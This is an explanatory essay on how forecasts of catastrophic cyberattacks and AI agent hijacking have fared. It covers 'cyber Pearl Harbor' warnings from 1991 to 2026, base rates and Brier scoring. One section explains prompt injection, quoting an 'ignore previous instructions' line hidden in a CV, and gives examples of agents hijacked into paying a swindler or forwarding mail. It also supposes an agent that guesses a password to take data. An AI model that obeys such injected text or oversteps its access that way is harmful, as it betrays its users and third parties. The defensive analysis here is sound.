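# Forecasts of catastrophic cyberattacks and of AI agent compromise: how they have fared and what they teach

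## What counts as a catastrophic attack, an agent compromise and a forecast

A catastrophic cyberattack is an attack on computer systems whose damage spreads far beyond its first victim, to an industry or a whole country. American officials and security experts have warned of one since 1991, often calling it a "cyber Pearl Harbor", after Japan's surprise attack on the US fleet in Hawaii in 1941. Since about 2023, security researchers have also predicted that outsiders will hijack AI agents and cause a first disaster through them. AI agents are systems that pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or an email account. Governments, insurers and companies base plans on these predictions. They are hard to check because forecasters mean very different things by "catastrophe", and many never make a claim that could turn out false.

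### Warnings, scenarios and forecasts

A forecast says whether an event will happen by a set date, or how likely it is, precisely enough that someone can later check whether it happened. An invented example is "There is a 4% chance that before 1 January 2029 a cyberattack stops at least half the country's card terminals for 24 hours or longer." A plain yes or no in place of the 4% would also make a forecast, but a cruder one. A central banker who says such an attack is "only a matter of time" has given a warning, which can never be proved wrong because it has no deadline. A consultancy might instead write a scenario, in which criminals corrupt a software update the week before Christmas, shops take only cash for four days and the economy loses $6 billion. Every detail may be plausible, but the reader still doesn't know whether the chance is one in five or one in five thousand.

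The best-known use of the Pearl Harbor image is a warning in this sense. In *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack*, a speech he gave as US Secretary of Defense, Panetta (2012) told business executives that attackers could derail trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminate city water supplies or shut down the power grid across large parts of the country. He gave no date or probability. *Resilience against Catastrophic Cyber Incidents* (2024) recounts a scenario from Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, in which an attack on the grid blacks out 15 US states for about 24 hours and costs $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. These figures estimate the cost of an assumed attack and don't predict that one will happen.

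Pew Research Center (2014), working with Elon University, came closer to collecting forecasts. It asked experts and interested members of the public whether, by 2025, a major cyberattack would have caused "widespread harm" to a nation's security and its capacity to defend itself and its people. The question had a date and a threshold, but Pew didn't ask for a probability, so a respondent who put the chance at 51% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 99%.

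Even a question with a date needs resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the answer is yes or no. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, compares them to a legal contract and says that two people who read them carefully should agree, before and after the event, on what would count. Its example of a bad question is "When will the United States collapse?" A better one would be what score the country will get in a named report in a named year. Metaculus resolves a question as ambiguous if the facts stay too unclear to settle it, and annuls it if a key assumption behind it no longer holds. Forecasters get no score in either case. Pew's question would have been hard to resolve because it put no number on "significant loss of life" and didn't specify who would add up the losses. The card-payment forecast above also doesn't specify who counts the failed terminals, or who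 decides that an attack and not a botched update caused the failure.

### Thresholds for catastrophe

*Resilience against Catastrophic Cyber Incidents* reports that no definition of a catastrophic cyber incident is widely accepted. According to the paper, the US Treasury relates the word "catastrophic" to the size of the loss, its spread across many organisations and the critical services affected. These criteria are sensible, but a forecaster needs a threshold, and writers have set very different ones.

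Panetta described a catastrophic attack as one that would cause "physical destruction and the loss of life" and would also paralyse and shock the nation. Pew's definition required either significant loss of life or tens of billions of dollars in losses, damage or theft, so financial harm alone could be enough. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) uses a much lower threshold than either. Its list of past events covers attacks that had a significant number of victims and caused at least $800 million in economic losses, in 2025 dollars. Johansmeyer had already said in War on the Rocks, a national-security outlet, that his standard requires mass impact but not mass injury or physical damage.

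Johansmeyer set the threshold at $800 million because a cutoff of $1 billion would have left him with 22 events since 1998 instead of 24. He also uses "catastrophe" in the insurer's sense, which is milder than the everyday one. According to *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026), the United States alone has about 70 property catastrophes a year in that sense, and most of them are minor. His count of 24 cyber catastrophes therefore doesn't mean 24 disasters on the scale of Pearl Harbor.

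One event can therefore pass one test and fail another. In the table below, only the first case is invented. Intruders stole the data of 148 million people from Equifax, a credit-reporting company. WannaCry was ransomware, which locks files so that attackers can demand payment. NotPetya was data-destroying software that Russia aimed at Ukraine and that spread worldwide. MyDoom was one of the costliest computer viruses on Johansmeyer's list. Losses are not adjusted for inflation.

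| Event | Physical destruction and deaths | Tens of billions of dollars | $800 million and many victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers derail a chemical train: 40 dead, $300 million in damage (invented) | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Equifax, 2017: $1.4 billion | Fails | Fails | Fails: one company |
| WannaCry, 2017: $4 billion | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| NotPetya, 2017: $10 billion | Fails | Borderline | Passes |
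| MyDoom, 2004: $38 billion | Fails | Passes | Passes |

The Equifax breach exposed many people and cost well over the threshold, but The Loop's *Surprising stats the worst economic losses from cyber catastrophes* excludes it because the breadth test counts organisations, not individuals. The forty deaths in the train case might satisfy Pew's alternative wording, depending on what "significant" means, but they would hardly paralyse a country, as Panetta's full description requires.

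Straub (2021), in *Defining, Evaluating, Preparing for and Responding to a Cyber Pearl Harbor*, tried to make the analogy more useful by dividing it into three parts: goal, event and impact. The 1941 attack was meant to deter the United States from fighting, it was surprising and damaging, and it united the public behind a war, the opposite of what Japan wanted. A cyberattack may resemble it in only some of these respects. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli program that wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, matches it on goal and event but not on impact, because the general public barely noticed it. North Korea's attack on the film company Sony matches only on goal, and the Equifax breach matches on none of the three. Of Straub's seven cases, only Russia's invasion of Crimea, with the cyberattacks that accompanied it, matches on all three.

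The decomposition helps show what a speaker has in mind, but it is a poor standard for judging forecasts. None of its three parts requires a death or financial loss, and judges could easily disagree about whether an event was "unexpected" or whether it made the public aware of the threat. Straub himself marks some cases "marginal". Under his scheme, a cyber Pearl Harbor, or something close to it, has already happened, but Crimea's cyberattacks, as he describes them, do not meet the test in Panetta's words.

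### What an AI agent is and how text can hijack it

In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software that equips the model with tools to take a range of actions at its own discretion. For example, a chatbot becomes an agent when it can plan a trip, open the airline's site and buy the ticket, rather than only answer questions.

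What an agent can do depends largely on what its owner permits. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes assistants that run code and connect to outside services, agents that browse the open web and agents that work inside a programmer's own files. An owner may let an agent read a mailbox but not send from it, grant one-time access to a document, or require approval for any irreversible step. Some developers offer a "logged out" mode in which the agent works without the user's passwords. Each restriction makes the agent less convenient, and an agent that asks before every click saves little time.

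Prompt injection works because the model receives the developer's instructions and the material for the task as one run of text, and predicts what should come next. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model may follow that line as an instruction, although the recruiter meant the CV only as data. Specialists call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker leaves text where the AI system will read it and never uses the system directly. In direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile text into the system.

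Prompt injection resembles an older attack, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by making the database keep commands and data separate, but a language model has no such separation. David C therefore argues that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection, and that designers should treat the model as "inherently confusable" and assume an attacker could do anything that direct access to the agent's tools would allow.

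This argument concerns the model itself and does not rule out safeguards outside it. Frontier Model Forum describes designs in which ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks forbidden actions, regardless of the model's output. It also recommends against combining all three parts of what practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An email agent that reads strangers' messages, sees the whole inbox and can write to anyone has all three, so a hidden instruction in one message could make it forward the others to a thief. If its owner lets it write only to approved addresses, the same attack gets the thief much less.

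### Who steers the agent

News reports and forecasts about AI agents and cyberattacks often group together three kinds of event, which differ in who, if anyone, directed the harm.

In an *agent compromise*, an outsider takes control of, or steers, an agent that someone else runs. For example, a shipping firm might use an agent to pay invoices, and a swindler might hide text in a supplier's invoice that leads the agent to send the swindler $2 million. This is an example of prompt injection. Other methods include planting false entries in an agent's memory and tampering with the tools it relies on.

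In an *agent-run attack*, a person uses agents to do most of the hacking. For example, a gang might use agents to break into the networks of regional hospitals and copy patient records. The agents are doing what their operators want, so they haven't been hijacked. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes this kind of misuse from agent security, and NIST told respondents to leave it out of their comments.

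An *unprompted agent attack* occurs when an AI agent attacks a third party without anyone telling it to. For example, a retailer asks its agent to compare wholesale prices, and the agent finds one supplier's list behind a login, guesses the password and takes the list. NIST has a related but wider category, the risk that an uncompromised model threatens security while it pursues the wrong objective, which would also include an agent that deletes its own user's files.

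Some real cases will be hard to classify. If an outsider hijacks a bank's agent and uses it to attack the bank's customers, the event is still an agent compromise because the agent belonged to someone else. The distinction matters for forecasts because a hundred agent-run attacks would show that criminals find agents useful, but would provide little evidence about how often outsiders take over the agents of honest firms.

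NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* counts an agent as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task, whether that task is as minor as sending a harmless email to a stranger or as serious as stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. A forecast of the first *major* compromise therefore has to add a threshold of money, victims or deaths.

### Base rates and scores

After setting a threshold, a forecaster can look up how often such events have happened. That frequency, per year or per opportunity, is the base rate, and the set of past cases used to calculate it is the reference class. Johansmeyer's 24 events between 1998 and 2025 come to about 0.86 a year. If events occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in a given year is about 58%. Raising the cutoff to the size of NotPetya leaves ten events and lowers the chance to about 30%. The choice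 of years also matters, because 14 of the 24 events fell between 1998 and 2004. A forecaster who starts counting in 2005 gets about 38% from the same list at the original threshold.

A count of events also leaves out their size. In Johansmeyer's estimates, two outbreaks, SoBig and MyDoom, account for more than a third of all losses. When a few extreme events make up much of the total, statisticians say the distribution has a heavy tail. The tail exponent measures how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger, so extreme losses are more common when the exponent is smaller. With an exponent of 1, losses above $20 billion are half as common as losses above $10 billion; with an exponent of 2, they are a quarter as common.

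The usual mark for a forecast with a probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose someone gives a 16% chance to a major attack by a certain date:

- No attack comes: (0.16 − 0)² = 0.0256, or about 0.026.
- The attack comes: (0.16 − 1)² = 0.7056, or about 0.71.

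The Brier score for a set of forecasts is the average of their individual scores. *A Brief on Brier Scores*, from the University of Virginia Library, points out that somebody who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. It also explains that published scores may not be comparable, because the original formula adds up the errors for both "happens" and "does not happen". This doubles every score on a yes-or-no question, so the worst possible score is 2 instead of 1.

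Brier, a US Weather Bureau meteorologist, proposed that formula in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by misstating their beliefs. He also showed that a forecaster with no skill should state the past frequency every time. The score to beat is therefore the one earned by always stating this base rate, and for rare events it is much harder to beat than 0.25.

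Calibration is a separate check of whether, for example, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Brier checked 85 rain forecasts this way and found that when the forecaster gave rain a chance of 80% or more, it rained only about half the time. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, did the same with 743 of its own predictions. They were reasonably well calibrated except at 90% and above, where staff were too confident, and the overall Brier score was 0.217.

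Checks like these need many resolved questions, and catastrophes are too rare to provide them. If an event happens once in twenty years, a forecaster who says 5% every year gets an average score of 0.0475 over that period, and one who says 1% gets 0.0491. The scores hardly differ, even though the second forecaster put the danger at a fifth of its actual frequency.

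## The case that a catastrophic cyberattack is coming

Hardly anyone who has warned of a cyber Pearl Harbor has stated a probability, so we can't calculate Brier scores for almost any of these warnings. We can still check each one for what the speaker expected, by when, and how bad the event had to be to count.

### The warnings from 1991 to 2019

Winn Schwartau, a security consultant, told a congressional committee on 27 June 1991 that government and business computers had so little protection that they were "an electronic Pearl Harbor waiting to happen". Schwartau (1994), in *Information Warfare*, repeated the line and wrote that the only question about a "computer Chernobyl" was who would cause it and when. He set no deadline for such an event and no threshold for what would count as one. He estimated that the "information warfare" already under way in the United States cost $100 billion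 to $300 billion a year, but he used the term so broadly that it included commercial spying and clerks selling personal records.

In a 1993 interview with Wired, which Elon University keeps in a database of early predictions, the futurist Alvin Toffler said that nobody needed to match tank with tank any longer to neutralise an enemy. His examples of possible attackers were drug traffickers and a "very, very smart hacker sitting in Tehran". Two years later Ronald Gove, of the defence contractor Science Applications International, said "I believe we are facing an electronic Pearl Harbor". According to his entry in the same database, anyone with a PC, a modem and some patience could do "a lot of damage". Neither man was more specific about the scale of the damage, and neither gave a date.

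John Deutch, the CIA director, predicted something milder than the catastrophic cyberattack he is often said to have forecast. When he gave evidence to a Senate subcommittee on 25 June 1996, Senator Sam Nunn brought up the phrase "electronic Pearl Harbor" and asked whether the country would need such a shock before it took the problem seriously, according to *CIA Fears UmpTeen InfoNukes* (1996), a press account of the hearing. Deutch replied that he didn't know whether one would come, but was "certainly prepared to predict some very, very large and uncomfortable incidents" (Air Force Magazine, 1996). The next day a newspaper reported that he had warned of "electronic Pearl Harbor" attacks, and *Stop saying 'cyber Pearl Harbor'* (Perera, 2012) took that article for the earliest public use of the phrase. Deutch's actual prediction has come true on almost any reading, but it could hardly have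 failed because he gave no date or size.

Jamie Gorelick, the deputy attorney general, was unequivocal a month later, telling senators that "we will have a cyber equivalent of Pearl Harbor at some point". Of the forecasts in this series, only the one from the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, included a year. The Christian Science Monitor's *The Coming Cyberwar* reported that the board warned of an electronic Pearl Harbor and expected terrorists, organised criminals and foreign spies to have a "widespread" capability for attacks on American information systems by 2005. The board gave no date for the attack itself. It also asked for $3 billion over five years, according to Government Executive (1997). The release of MyDoom before the end of 2005 gave some support to the forecast about capability, but no attack had paralysed the country by then.

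In 1998 several officials made their warnings conditional. Tenet (1998), Deutch's successor at the CIA, told the Senate that information warfare could deal the country a "crippling blow" if it did not take strong measures. At the same hearing Kenneth Minihan, director of the National Security Agency (NSA), spoke of "a window of opportunity for an electronic Pearl Harbor", though Government Executive's *Experts warn of danger of cyber attacks* (1998) records that both men thought random hackers were the more immediate problem. *FBI warns 'electronic Pearl Harbor' possible* reported that the FBI's Michael Vatis told Congress to expect the electronic equivalent of Pearl Harbor or the Oklahoma City bombing unless the government took every precaution, and that he conceded nothing of the kind had yet happened. Warnings worded this way are hard to prove wrong, because if no attack comes, the speaker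 can credit the precautions.

Mike McConnell, Minihan's predecessor at the NSA, called the United States "more vulnerable than any other nation on Earth", and The Independent quoted him alongside several similar remarks. His claim compares countries, so its truth doesn't depend on whether anyone ever attacks. But McConnell had more influence than most of the others. As Director of National Intelligence, he persuaded President George W. Bush that the danger was urgent, and in January 2008 Bush signed a directive that began a cybersecurity programme costing billions of dollars.

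Richard Clarke, who advised two presidents on counterterrorism and computer security, used the Pearl Harbor comparison inconsistently. Perera reports that in 2006 Clarke warned of a future "digital Pearl Harbor" in which terrorists shut down power grids and damage nuclear plants and oil refineries. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Cyber Pearl Harbor'* notes that his 2010 book *Cyber War* warned of an electronic Pearl Harbor. But according to Straub, Clarke also spoke of "daily digital Pearl Harbors". A commentary at LinuxSecurity objected that if an event of that size had occurred, nobody would need an official to announce it.

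Leon Panetta repeated the warning for at least eight years. He gave it to Congress as CIA director in early 2011. In June 2012, as Secretary of Defense, he told senators that the technical capability to paralyse the country already existed and that there was "a high risk", the closest he came to giving a probability. Four months later, in the speech to business executives, he also said "This is a pre-9/11 moment". Atlantic Council's *Panetta on cyber threats to the US* reproduced that line with his appeal to Congress for help. Panetta renewed the warning in 2019. He gave a threshold for what would count as such an attack, but never a date by which he expected it.

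### Shorter deadlines in 2026

AI has made the warnings more urgent and a little more precise. In June 2026 an alliance of intelligence agencies said that AI models able to launch major attacks and overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses were months away (Regan, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*, 2026). Later in the year more than 100 signatories of an open letter, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned of a "limited window" to prepare (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window" to defend against AI*, 2026). In November Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote in a letter that the country's defences "are not keeping pace" (Greig and Smalley, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*, 2026). Leiserson told two House subcommittees about a "coming storm" (*Upheaval, Action, Leadership*,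 2026).

The most sweeping version of this case comes from the news site Axios. For *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) talked to more than 50 leaders in government, AI, business and security, who all expected constant and highly disruptive attacks on companies and infrastructure over the next 18 months. The reporters said they were writing "neither to forecast nor frighten". Their article still has a deadline, but "highly disruptive" is so vague that the leaders could claim they were right after almost any bad month.

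Bridgewater, a hedge fund, came closest to a real forecast. It said it was managing money on the basis of "a one-in-three chance of an economically destabilizing attack within the next year". Bridgewater gave a probability and a deadline but didn't say what would count as economically destabilizing. If an attack as costly as NotPetya would count, the forecast roughly matches the base rate, since such events have about a 30% chance of happening in any year, based on Johansmeyer's list. If the attack has to destabilize the American economy as a whole, nothing on that list qualifies, and one in three is an extraordinary claim.

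The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are Tech Outages a Warning of an AI Pearl Harbor?* (2026), published on 2 December, revived the Pearl Harbor comparison after a run of failures the previous month at Microsoft, several airlines, JPMorgan Chase and other organisations. Adam Segal, the council's specialist, thought that most of the company outages came from hurried repairs to flaws that AI had found. Intruders had also broken into the FBI and other agencies, but as far as he could tell, they were after data or secrets and had not tried to disable infrastructure. He said investigators were still working out who was behind the break-ins.

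### Who spread the warnings, and on what evidence

The fullest study of this history is Lawson and Middleton's *Cyber Pearl Harbor* (2019), which traces the analogy through American public debate from 1991 until just before Russia's interference in the 2016 presidential election. The two communication scholars systematically analysed the content of texts and examined how speakers used the comparison to persuade. They found that government officials did most to drive the fear and that news media repeated the officials' claims uncritically. The claims were often vague about who would attack and often lacked supporting evidence. In their summary for C4ISRNET, *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* (2019), they add that academic and industry experts had criticised the analogy all along, but officials kept using it.

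The Deutch hearing fits this account very well, since a senator's question became a CIA director's warning overnight. *Security in Cyberspace* (1996), a staff statement prepared for the same Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations inquiry, also fits. It said that "little data" existed for a reliable assessment of the threat to the nation's information infrastructure, and in the next sentence called what was known "extremely disturbing".

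The best evidence may be secret, and weak public evidence doesn't make a warning false. But in the case where outsiders could check, the secret evidence was thin. The Pentagon promoted Panetta's October 2012 speech as containing newly declassified information about the threat, but Brookings' *Pentagon Chief Reveals 'Classified' Cyber Threats … That You Read in August* pointed out that security websites had published that information two months earlier.

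Two of the study's other conclusions are less secure. Lawson and Middleton say "cyber Pearl Harbor" kept a largely stable meaning for 25 years: catastrophic physical damage from attacks on infrastructure. Straub disagrees, citing Clarke's talk of daily Pearl Harbors and an NSA director who applied the phrase to the Sony breach, which destroyed no infrastructure. Lawson and Middleton also argue that the fixation on doom distracted the country from the kind of interference Russia carried out in 2016. They quote security experts who agree, but it's hard to show that officials would have seen the operation coming if they had never heard of a cyber Pearl Harbor. Only months before, James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, had told Congress that "cyber Armageddon" was not the real threat, so at least one senior official was not fixated on catastrophe.

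### The argument behind the warnings

There is a better argument for the warners' conclusion than most of them gave. It needs no secret intelligence:

1. Essential services run on networks that outsiders can enter, and a failure in one service can stop others.
2. Some states can turn access to a network into physical damage, and have already placed themselves inside other countries' infrastructure.
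3. At some point one of them will have a reason to strike that outweighs its fear of retaliation.

The case doesn't require the danger in any one year to be high. Suppose the chance of a true cyber Pearl Harbor has been 2% a year since 1991. Over 35 years, that makes one slightly more likely than not but leaves a 49% chance of none, so the quiet record is consistent with this estimate. The record counts against an estimate of 10% a year, because the chance of 35 quiet years would then have been only one in forty.

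The record best supports the claim that these systems are vulnerable. In June 1991, the month of Schwartau's testimony, a mistake in a switching protocol cut off 6.7 million telephone lines in Washington for several hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In November 2026, at least eight American systems failed within six days. The Cipher Brief's *The National Security Threat Hiding Inside America's Infrastructure* (2026) traces the Microsoft failure partly to a software bug that had gone unnoticed since July. It also reports that a flood of network traffic disrupted ageing equipment, which led the aviation authority to stop flights across the country. If accidents can cause such failures, an attacker presumably can too. But the services came back, mostly within hours or a day.

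Exercises also support this case, with a similar gap between gaining access and causing harm. The Christian Science Monitor's *Wars of the future... today* described a US government exercise in which hackers gained full control in 36 of the government's 40,000 networks. The newspaper wrote that real attackers could have blacked out Los Angeles, Chicago, Washington and New York. The hackers did not cut power to any city, so the blackout claim is an inference from the access they gained.

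Stuxnet showed that code can break machines. Straub recounts how it looked for particular Siemens controllers in a particular configuration, altered the commands they sent to Iran's centrifuges, and reported false readings so that everything seemed normal until the centrifuges failed. It was so narrowly targeted that it did very little to computers without those controllers, which makes it a poor model for a national catastrophe.

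The attacks on Ukraine's power grid come closer to the catastrophe that people have warned of. In December 2015 Russian hackers took over the control systems of three regional electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Engineers went to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. The best example of a near miss came a year later, when a more automated attack on a transmission station near Kyiv cut about a fifth of the city's power for roughly an hour. In 2019 analysts at the security firm Dragos concluded that the 2016 attackers had also tried to disable protective equipment, so that the grid might be damaged when engineers reconnected it, but had made errors.

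There is also good evidence that attackers have positioned themselves in advance. VandeHei and Allen cite Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by Beijing, as a sign that China saw this moment coming. In February 2024 American and allied agencies reported that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years, in sectors including energy, water, transport and communications. The agencies saw little in those networks worth spying on and judged that the group was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis.

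This evidence shows that a state can cause a blackout, but not that it can paralyse a country. The blackout from the worst attack on a grid so far lasted six hours and affected fewer people than a bad storm, even though the attacker was a major cyber power that had targeted Ukraine for years. A larger and longer blackout may well be possible, but the case for it rests on engineering judgement and scenarios.

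Those who warn of a catastrophic attack and those who doubt it disagree most about the third premise, motive. Schwartau argued that since 1945 the United States had planned its defence around what its adversaries could do rather than what they intended, and that it should plan the defence of its computers the same way. By that standard, Volt Typhoon alone is cause for alarm. Perera thinks intentions matter more. He argues that an attack on the scale of Pearl Harbor would take place within a wider conflict, and only if the attacker expected to gain more than it would lose from a certain and furious American response. A Cato Institute commentary on the SolarWinds breach, a Russian spying operation found in 2020, draws a similar lesson from 1941, when Japan attacked out of desperation.

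Russia has shown that a state will attack a power grid, though its target was a weaker neighbour it was already fighting. The most likely occasion for such an attack on the United States is a crisis over Taiwan. *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the organisers of an October 2026 exercise wanted Washington to prepare for attacks that disrupt civilian services and put pressure on Taipei without setting off open war. That is a believable motive for a limited attack, but not for a catastrophic one. A government that wants to avoid open war has strong reason not to cause thousands of deaths, and one already at war can use missiles instead. Sceptics build on this point and on others that George Smith made as early as 1998 in *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology.

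### Did the warnings prevent the attack?

Those who warn of a cyber Pearl Harbor can say that 35 years have passed without one because people listened. Schwartau made this argument in 2000, when he put his book online. He wrote that the event had "thankfully" not happened, and that the debate had led to greater security than he had thought possible.

The warnings led to Bush's programme of 2008 and, before that, to the National Infrastructure Protection Center (NIPC), which Clarke persuaded President Clinton to set up to deal with both terrorists and hackers. Center for Inquiry (2006) reports that in the years just before September 2001, the NIPC spent all the increases Congress had earmarked against terrorism on FBI agents for hacking cases. So the warnings changed what the government did and drew money away from counterterrorism, but it is much harder to say whether they stopped an attack.

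The year 2000 problem is the usual example of a disaster that warnings prevented. Many programs stored the year as two digits and might read 2000 as 1900, and people feared that banks, power stations and air traffic systems would fail together at midnight. The US Commerce Department estimated that Americans spent about $100 billion on the problem. Very little went wrong, which those who had paid for the repairs took as proof that the repairs were worthwhile. Others said there had never been much to repair.

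A comparison between countries supports the doubters. Italy and Russia started late and spent far less for their size than the United States or Britain. The State Department was worried enough to let non-essential staff leave its embassies in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Moldova over the new year, but the power stayed on there too. Many small American firms had done nothing to prepare, and they did not suffer widespread failures.

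This comparison is imperfect, because Russia depended less on computers and countries that started late could use repairs that software makers had already written. An Italian bank running a corrected American program, for example, benefited from American spending. The date fault was also real. A hospital computer in Sheffield that mishandled dates in 2000 gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, and a ground system that processed pictures from American spy satellites failed for several hours. The repairs probably prevented many such local failures, but there is little sign that they prevented a general collapse, since places that skipped most of the work didn't collapse.

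The most useful evidence that a precaution prevented disaster would come from places that are alike in everything except the precaution, with much more harm where it was missing. Testing the danger directly also helps. Before 2000, an engineer could set an unrepaired computer's clock forward and see what broke. For cyberattacks, the closest equivalent is an attempt that defenders catch in progress. In April 2022, Ukrainian officials and the security firm ESET stopped an attack on high-voltage substations that, according to a deputy energy minister, would have cut power to about two million people. The defenders did prevent a blackout, because the attacker, the tools and the intention were all there. No comparable case is publicly known for an attack that would have paralysed a country. A captured plan for such an attack, abandoned because the defences had become too good, would strongly support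 the warners' reply that precautions have prevented one.

Comparing protected with unprotected places is harder when attackers choose their targets, since there may be nobody who wants to attack a poorly defended town. On balance, though, this weakens the reply that good defences have prevented a catastrophe. If good defences were what held attackers back, they would go where the defences were bad, and the warners have always insisted that there are plenty of such places. Schwartau complains that corporate security "is not any better" in the same foreword that credits the debate with greater security. Panetta thought the country unready in 2012, and Cantwell and Rounds think so now. Somebody who believes that the defences have been poor for 35 years can't also credit them with preventing a catastrophe. Perera believes that security did improve, but still found it odd to defend a warning this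 way when the people who issue it never say that the danger has receded. Lack of motive, or fear of retaliation, is a simpler explanation for why no catastrophic attack has happened.

The software repairs of late 2026 may show more clearly than those for the year 2000 whether fixing flaws prevented serious harm. Companies are fixing flaws that AI has found, some faster than others, and attackers can use similar AI to look for the same flaws. If firms that patch late suffer much worse attacks than similar firms that patch in time, the difference will give an estimate of the harm that patching prevented.

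## The case that the danger has been overstated

### Jokes, guesses and missing evidence

In a 1998 article for Issues in Science and Technology, George Smith argued that outsiders could check very little of what officials said about the danger of cyberattacks, and that much of what they could check was wrong. He described a December 1996 article in the FBI's magazine for police officers that warned of a computer virus called "Clinton", which supposedly deleted itself when it couldn't decide which program to infect. The virus and the article's other examples were April Fool's jokes from a computer magazine. The FBI sent the issue to 55,000 people.

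His best example is the claim, often repeated in newspapers and reports, that hackers broke into Pentagon computers 250,000 times in 1995. The agency that supplied the figure had received about 500 reports of intrusions. It believed it learned of only 0.2% of intrusions, so it multiplied by 500. If it had assumed 2%, its estimate would have been 25,000. Kevin Ziese, who had led the investigation of a well-known break-in at an Air Force laboratory, called the 250,000 figure bogus and said users' mistakes and harmless probes had inflated it.

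Smith was just as unimpressed by Eligible Receiver, an exercise in which National Security Agency staff played the attackers. In one part, they assumed that a hoax email about a failure of the 911 emergency line would overload the system because everyone who read it would dial 911. John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, said the Pentagon hadn't let the team shut down the power grid but had made it prove that it knew how. The Pentagon wouldn't publish the proof. Smith also pointed out that an executive at Science Applications International, which sold computer security, had played a leading part in writing a Defense Science Board report that recommended spending $580 million on security research. The company also employed Ronald Gove, who had given some of the early warnings.

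None of this shows that the danger was imaginary, and Smith didn't say it was. People who sell protection against a threat can be right that it exists. Smith's arguments about the technology have held up less well. He wrote that no virus had shown any use as a weapon, and that armed forces would struggle to hire people who could write a good one. Stuxnet proved him wrong on both counts about a decade later. He had also said that a useful virus would require intimate knowledge of its target, and Stuxnet's makers had that knowledge. His warning that a virus can hit its owner's friends has held up better, since NotPetya spread back into Russian companies.

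Michael Stohl, a scholar of terrorism, found a similar gap in 2007 between what people feared from terrorists and what terrorists did with computers. They used the internet constantly, but to raise money, recruit and plan, much as other organisations do. In one of the closest cases to a cyberterrorist attack, a man in Queensland released about a million litres of sewage into local waterways after the council turned him down for a job. Lawson (2011), in *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, cites Stohl among those who explain the gap partly by psychology, because cyberterrorism combines fear of terrorists with fear of the unknown and of new technology. Those fears may well explain why people believed the warnings, but they do not show that the warnings were wrong. Stohl's finding is also limited to terrorists, so it is weak evidence about states, which carried out the most destructive attacks of the following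 years.

### Would society fall apart?

Lawson, later Middleton's co-author on the history of the Pearl Harbor analogy, was willing to assume that hackers could knock out power, banking and transport at once. But he doubted that this would cause the panic and collapse that such forecasts usually predict.

He compares people who warn of catastrophic cyberattacks to the air-power theorists of the 1920s, who believed that an industrial country was so interdependent that bombing would paralyse it almost at once. When New York had blackouts in the 1930s and nothing very terrible happened, the theorists replied that a deliberate blackout would be different. In the Second World War, bombers destroyed more cities than in any earlier war, but the survivors mostly stayed calm and went back to work. Britain, Germany and Italy all generated more electricity during the war. Within a day of the atomic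 bomb, staff of Hiroshima's 12 banks had gathered in one branch and begun making payments.

Peacetime failures look similar. In August 2003, a blackout hit 50 million people in the United States and Canada, lasted up to two days and cost between $4 billion and $10 billion. New Yorkers directed traffic themselves, and a sociologist who walked around the city found no rise in crime and saw some people having fun.

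This is strong evidence against the most lurid scenarios but weaker evidence against a catastrophe in any ordinary sense. The air-power theorists were wrong about panic but right that bombers could wreck cities, and the bombing killed hundreds of thousands of people. Hiroshima's bank clerks showed great resilience, but they did so during one of the worst events in history. Blackouts can also kill people even when the public stays calm. Lawson counted few if any deaths from the 2003 blackout, but the epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell later estimated that about 90 more people than usual had died in New York City alone. That blackout was also short, and help could come from places that still had power. Nobody knows how people would behave if a whole country went without electricity for a month.

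### What counts as war

Thomas Rid objects partly to the word "war". In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2013), which grew out of a 2012 article with the same title, he argues that talk of war distracts from the real problem of non-violent confrontation through espionage, sabotage and subversion. In the article, he argued that an act of war must have a political motive, serve as a means to an end, and be at least potentially lethal. He thought that no cyberattack had met all three conditions and that none was likely to.

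Stone (2012), in *Cyber War Will Take Place!*, replied that Rid had conflated force, violence and lethality. War requires force, and force produces violence, Stone says, but violence can be done to things as well as people. In 1943 American bombers twice attacked the German town of Schweinfurt to destroy its ball-bearing factories. One raid killed 203 people on the ground and the other killed 276, but those deaths were incidental to the purpose. To explain how typing could count as force, Stone compares it to a stiletto, whose sharp point turns a gentle push into a fatal wound.

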